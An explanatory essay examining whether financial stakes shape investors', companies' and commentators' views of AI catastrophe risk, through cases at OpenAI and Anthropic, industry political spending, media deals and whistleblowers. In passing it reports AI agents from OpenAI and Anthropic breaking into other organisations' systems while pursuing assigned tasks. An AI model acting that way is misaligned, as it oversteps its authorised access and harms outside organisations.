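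Researchers could use a list experiment to find out whether investors hide their fears. Half of the investors would see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half would see the same four plus a fifth, that AI has more than a 5% chance of killing most people by 2050. If the averages were 1.9 and 2.2, the difference would imply that about 30% of investors agree with the fifth statement, although nobody could tell which ones. If only 10% agreed when asked openly, about 20% would be hiding their view.

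Testing for motivated belief requires financial stakes that people didn't choose. Some stock exchanges distribute popular new shares to small investors by lottery, so the winners and losers are alike on average before the draw. If an AI company sold shares this way, researchers could ask both groups a few months later how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. Lower estimates among the winners would suggest that owning the shares had changed their minds. Researchers could also ask whether they would support a law that slowed every AI company equally, which would help identify investors who are worried but feel powerless.

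Such a survey would need far more people than Bank of America's has. Researchers disagree widely, so individual estimates could plausibly differ from the average by 20 percentage points, typically. In that case, detecting a two-point difference between shareholders and others would take about 1,600 people in each group. With the 190 managers who answered in September split into two equal groups, only a difference of about eight points or more could be reliably detected.

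## Cases: when money, publicity and safety decisions meet

No survey has linked what investors own to what they believe about AI catastrophe, but court testimony, securities filings and press reports record how money affected particular decisions. These records often show who pushed for what but rarely why, so readers usually have to infer the motives.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. It needed more money than donors had committed, so in 2019 it created a company in which investors could own a stake while the non-profit's board kept control, according to Fortune (2023). The directors had no legal duty to increase profits for shareholders. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with them.

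The directors' reasons for firing Altman were more mixed than the common account of a fight between safety and profit. Helen Toner, one of the directors, testified in 2026 that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). Part of the evidence did involve safety. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports testimony from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Altman told the court he is honest and trustworthy. Murati had also wanted him to stay because she feared the company would fall apart without him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).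 None of this testimony shows that the directors acted because they saw a specific danger of catastrophe.

The investors' reasons are better documented. Business Today (2023) reports that the venture firm Thrive Capital was leading a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and expected to finish it as early as December. Sacra's *OpenAI governance by force* estimates that Khosla Ventures' original $50 million was worth $4.3 billion at that price. The estimate seems to ignore dilution from later share sales, so the real figure was probably lower. *OpenAI's investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back* (Beltran, 2023) reports that venture investors wanted Altman back because OpenAI might become worthless without him, and that some were considering suing the board.

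Thrive still planned to buy the employees' shares if Altman returned, but it had not yet sent the money, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman*. Every employee with shares to sell therefore had a financial reason to want him back. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and his colleagues. It would also accept his return to OpenAI if the directors resigned and the company changed its governance.

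Of OpenAI's 770 employees, 745 signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman returned as chief executive five days after the board dismissed him, and Toner lost her seat. The share sale went ahead. The investor Vinod Khosla said OpenAI was "the same or better off" than before the crisis, according to GZERO Media.

Money probably can't explain all of those signatures. Only 25 people didn't sign, so the signatories almost certainly included recent hires with few shares to sell. Some employees admired Altman, some shared Murati's fear of a collapse, and some signed after colleagues pleaded with them. It would help to know whether people with more shares signed sooner, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

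The crisis is strong evidence that investors had power over OpenAI even though they couldn't vote out its directors. They could withhold money, and Microsoft could hire the staff. The crisis is much weaker evidence of what investors believed about the risk from AI. An investor who put the risk of extinction at 20% would have had the same reason to protect a $4.3 billion stake as one who dismissed the risk, and the board had not told investors that keeping Altman would endanger anyone.

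### The cap on profits

OpenAI's 2019 structure also limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that went to the non-profit. Khosla's $50 million investment could therefore return at most $5 billion. That limit hardly mattered when OpenAI was small, but by Sacra's estimate, the stake was worth close to that much by late 2023.

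A cap makes gambling less attractive to an investor who is near it. Suppose a risky project would either triple the value of Khosla's stake or wipe it out. Without a cap, success would make the stake worth $12.9 billion, so an investor who cared only about her average return would accept up to a 67% chance of losing everything. With the cap, success would make it worth only $5 billion, and she would accept at most a 14% chance. Investors who bought later at higher prices were further from their limits, so the cap would have restrained them less.

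OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Investors' contracts had let them take back or withhold money if OpenAI didn't restructure. Those who supplied $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if the change didn't happen within two years, and SoftBank could halve the $40 billion it had promised in 2025.

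These terms show that investors paid for the change, but not that it made OpenAI more reckless. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint directors, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted that its safety committee be able to stop a release. But the foundation also owns more than a fifth of the company, so the body that oversees safety would lose a great deal of money if it stopped a profitable release. Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift toward profit-making failed in May 2026 because he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

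### A dropped pledge and a postponed listing

Anthropic has a policy on when to slow development or strengthen its safeguards. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

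The new condition follows the logic of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and someone who owned no shares in Anthropic could accept it. But a pause would also have cost Anthropic revenue, and the policy's wording isn't enough to tell which consideration mattered more. The best evidence that money matters comes from Samuel Marks, who leads one of the company's safety teams. Speaking in a personal capacity, he said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that commercial pressure is one reason they keep going. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports his remarks, which were about developers in general, not the February decision.

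In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not list its shares that year, within days of Altman backing Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. Investors seem to have gotten less than they wanted, since anyone who had hoped to sell shares in 2026 would have to wait.

Ordinary business reasons could explain the delay just as well. A public offering would have required OpenAI to describe its risks in detail, only weeks after it disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems. A company that can raise money privately also gives up less by waiting. The announcement does not show how much safety had to do with the decision.

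### Who can outvote whom at Anthropic

During the crisis at OpenAI, investors and customers asked Anthropic whether the same thing could happen there. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Anthropic had five classes of stock by the time it listed its shares in November 2026. The table draws on NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

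| Class | Intended holders | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | 49.9% of votes on general matters |
| F (one share) | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% of votes on general matters |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on limited matters |
| N | Strategic business partners | No general votes |

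Public investors can't outvote the founders, even if they all vote together. The trust's members, who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, choose four of the seven directors but can't dismiss Amodei themselves. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

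Anthropic's prospectus warns that the company's decisions may conflict with shareholders' "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had predicted that the company's public benefit status could lead some investors to value its shares less. Investors still paid more than the planned price range for shares that gave them little say over the company. Many presumably expected its mission to cost them little.

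This structure protects the founders from other shareholders but not from their own financial interests. Each founder has between 241 million and 245 million shares, including some options, worth about $20 billion at the $83 offer price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. The trustees are the only people in the table whose role requires them to have no financial interest in the company.

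OpenAI's crisis also showed that investors can get their way without votes. Google and Amazon each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion and supply much of its computing power. Anthropic's employees also own shares and could leave.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote in a message quoted by Hindustan Times. He added that the money raised put the company in a stronger position to do the right thing.

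Anthropic's accounts partly support him. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal, and the share sales brought in roughly $105 billion more. Together these would cover more than three times the $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within twelve months, so the company could afford to hold back a new system for a year. A much longer delay would be harder because its commitments total about $895 billion, or thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

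Amodei's promise also goes further than the prospectus. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own, but will do the rest of what Amodei proposed in September only if the whole industry does too. Anthropic itself would judge when it has enough confidence, and it dropped a similar pledge in February. A convincing test of the promise would be whether Anthropic accepted a long, expensive delay while a rival pulled ahead.

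### Investors and suppliers who dismiss the danger

The best-known dismissal of catastrophic AI risk by an investor is *Why AI Will Save the World*, which Marc Andreessen published in June 2023. His venture firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups. He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people build and control. He calls it a category error to expect AI to decide to kill us, because it isn't alive and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also objects that people who predict disaster offer no testable hypothesis, and argues that holding AI back would sacrifice enormous benefits and could let China take the lead.

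The demand for a testable claim is fair, and Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about probabilities. The toaster argument is much weaker, because a system doesn't have to be alive to cause harm. Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, apparently while just pursuing the tasks they had been given. The comparison also fits badly with the rest of the essay, in which AI tutors every child and advises every scientist and general.

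Andreessen has a documented financial interest in AI, but its effect on his opinion is undocumented. He was enthusiastic about software long before the current AI boom, so he may have invested in AI because he was optimistic about it.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang dismissed doomsday scenarios as unfounded after AI shares fell in September 2026, and said that companies had made great progress in defending against cyberattacks, according to the Los Angeles Times. Progress against cyberattacks doesn't address the warning that people could lose control of AI systems much more capable than today's.

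Nvidia would lose orders in a slowdown, so Huang's view suits his interests. Amodei's company, Anthropic, also earns its money from AI, yet he warns about it. Explaining both men's views by their incentives means saying that Nvidia profits from selling chips to everybody, while Anthropic might profit from rules that hold back its rivals. Both claims are plausible, but incentives could explain either view, which makes the explanation hard to test against what the two men say.

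The industry has also spent heavily on American elections. Leading the Future, a political fund, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers that included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund says it wants a single set of national rules, arguing that differing state laws would slow American companies and help China. It has campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored a state law on AI safety. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour stricter AI rules.

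A company can sincerely think that state laws are harmful and also expect to make more money without them, so we can't infer from the donations what the donors believe about catastrophe. The donations do show how much some people in the industry will pay to influence policy, and that those people disagree with each other.

### Ties between AI companies and the press

In spring 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, an online talk show about technology and business. Mowshowitz responded "RIP" in *OpenAI #16*. OpenAI has paid many publishers to use their articles, including the Associated Press, the *Financial Times* and News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI also helped pay for new local newsrooms at Axios, whose reporters later asked financiers whether they worried about extinction. AI companies also pay online creators to advertise their products.

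A publisher with such a contract has a reason to keep the AI company happy when it comes up for renewal. But publishers may also want to appear independent, and a newspaper in dispute with an AI company has an interest of its own. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission.

No published study seems to have tested whether these deals change what news outlets print about AI. The nearest evidence concerns advertising. *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (Reuter and Zitzewitz, 2006) found that personal finance magazines were more likely to recommend investment funds whose managers had advertised with them, but found no such pattern in two national newspapers. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2021) found that American newspapers covered car safety recalls less when the manufacturer had regularly advertised with them.

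The recall study is the closer comparison because it concerns news of danger, not just product recommendations. It suggests that an AI company's money might reduce coverage of that company's accidents. The money's effect on coverage of extinction risk is harder to predict, since some AI companies talk about extinction themselves.

### Whether warnings are good for business

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, gave the name "criti-hype" to criticism that depends on the hype it criticises. In a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, he complained that many critics accept a company's boasts about its product and describe the results as terrible instead of wonderful. This gives the critic an alarming story and the company free publicity for its claim that the product is powerful. On this view, a warning that Claude might end the world makes Claude look impressive and distracts from duller questions,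 such as whether it works.

Andreessen adds a political motive, borrowing an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. When the United States banned alcohol, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers gained by selling illegal alcohol at a higher price. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups and free, open models. He says some of the apparent Baptists are bootleggers too, because universities, charities and other organisations pay them to worry.

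The financial analyst Gil Luria made much the same charge against Anthropic and OpenAI after Amodei's call to slow down. The arithmetic supports the charge. If complying with a new safety law cost $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a start-up with sales of $100 million. Large AI companies could therefore gain from a law even if they had to obey it too.

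The timing is also convenient, since Anthropic's leaders were warning about superintelligence within weeks of asking investors for a record sum. In a letter calling for an international treaty, the British politician Darren Jones described a debate that ran from fears of the end of humanity to claims of "marketing hype". "Either way, governments must now step in," he wrote, according to City AM. But a government that thought the warnings were hype would have little reason to negotiate a treaty on superintelligence.

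However, companies have not always treated warnings as good publicity. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. A company that expected criticism to help sales would have had no reason to threaten people to prevent it. But the agreements covered criticism of OpenAI, not general remarks about how powerful AI might become, so OpenAI could have welcomed alarm about the technology while suppressing complaints about its own conduct.

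The marketing theory best explains warnings that a company makes in its own name, especially if they are vague about when the danger would come and whose fault it would be. It explains less well why an employee would say that her employer is behaving irresponsibly. It also can't account for the university researchers who give high estimates of the risk and have no product to sell, although Andreessen would reply that some of them have grants.

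### People who paid to warn

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI and left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. *The New York Times* reported that the shares were worth about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's wealth. After the agreements became public, OpenAI dropped its threat to take the shares and he kept them, but he couldn't have known that when he refused.

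Kokotajlo later became famous for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI develops very quickly and may destroy humanity. But someone who wanted only fame could have signed, kept the money and written about the dangers of AI in general.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, ten weeks before its shares began trading. NDTV reported that he resigned before his shares vested, giving up shares he would have received by staying. He said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was "acting responsibly". His posts made him known around the world overnight, which may benefit him, but he could have had both the money and the fame by waiting. The reports don't include the amount he gave up.

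Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and kept his job. Anthropic's spokesperson responded to the row by saying the company had "always been transparent" about AI's risks. Anthropic's staff may therefore risk less by giving warnings than staff at a company that prefers silence. Hubinger's statement is weaker evidence of sincerity than Coxon's resignation, because nobody has shown that he risked anything by making it. He also said that he is worried about later systems that help to build their own successors and that the risk from current models is low, which a salesman would have had little reason to add.

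People who accept a large loss to speak out are probably sincere, which is good evidence against the claim that all warnings are advertising. They could still be mistaken, and these are only the cases that reached the newspapers, which leave out employees who concluded that the risk was small and stayed, as well as those who were frightened but kept quiet until their shares vested.

### Investors who warn

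Some investors discuss the danger openly. Paul Tudor Jones, a hedge fund manager, told CNBC in May 2025 that leading AI developers at a private conference had taken seriously a 10% chance that AI would kill half of humanity within twenty years. In October he told CNBC that share prices could rise a good deal further before a final peak, as they had in 1999.

The two statements are consistent. On Rolfes's assumptions, a 10% chance of disaster over twenty years would lower Anthropic's value by roughly 8%, even if the disaster destroyed the company. Share prices can rise by much more than that within months. Jones, a famous investor, also talked about mass death on television without any obvious damage to his career, though a junior analyst might not be as safe.

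Jaan Tallinn, who helped to create Skype, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, and has given many millions of dollars to AI safety research. He also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* names him among the early investors who could gain most from the listing.

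His investment may have been a way to fund a cautious company, on the reasoning that less careful investors would otherwise have funded less careful ones. It may also have helped create another competitor in a race he fears. Both could be true. His profits could pay for a great deal of safety research, but they also give him a reason to prefer the first account. The money didn't create his concern, since he was warning about AI long before he bought the shares. But outsiders can't tell whether he would be more critical of Anthropic if he owned none of it.
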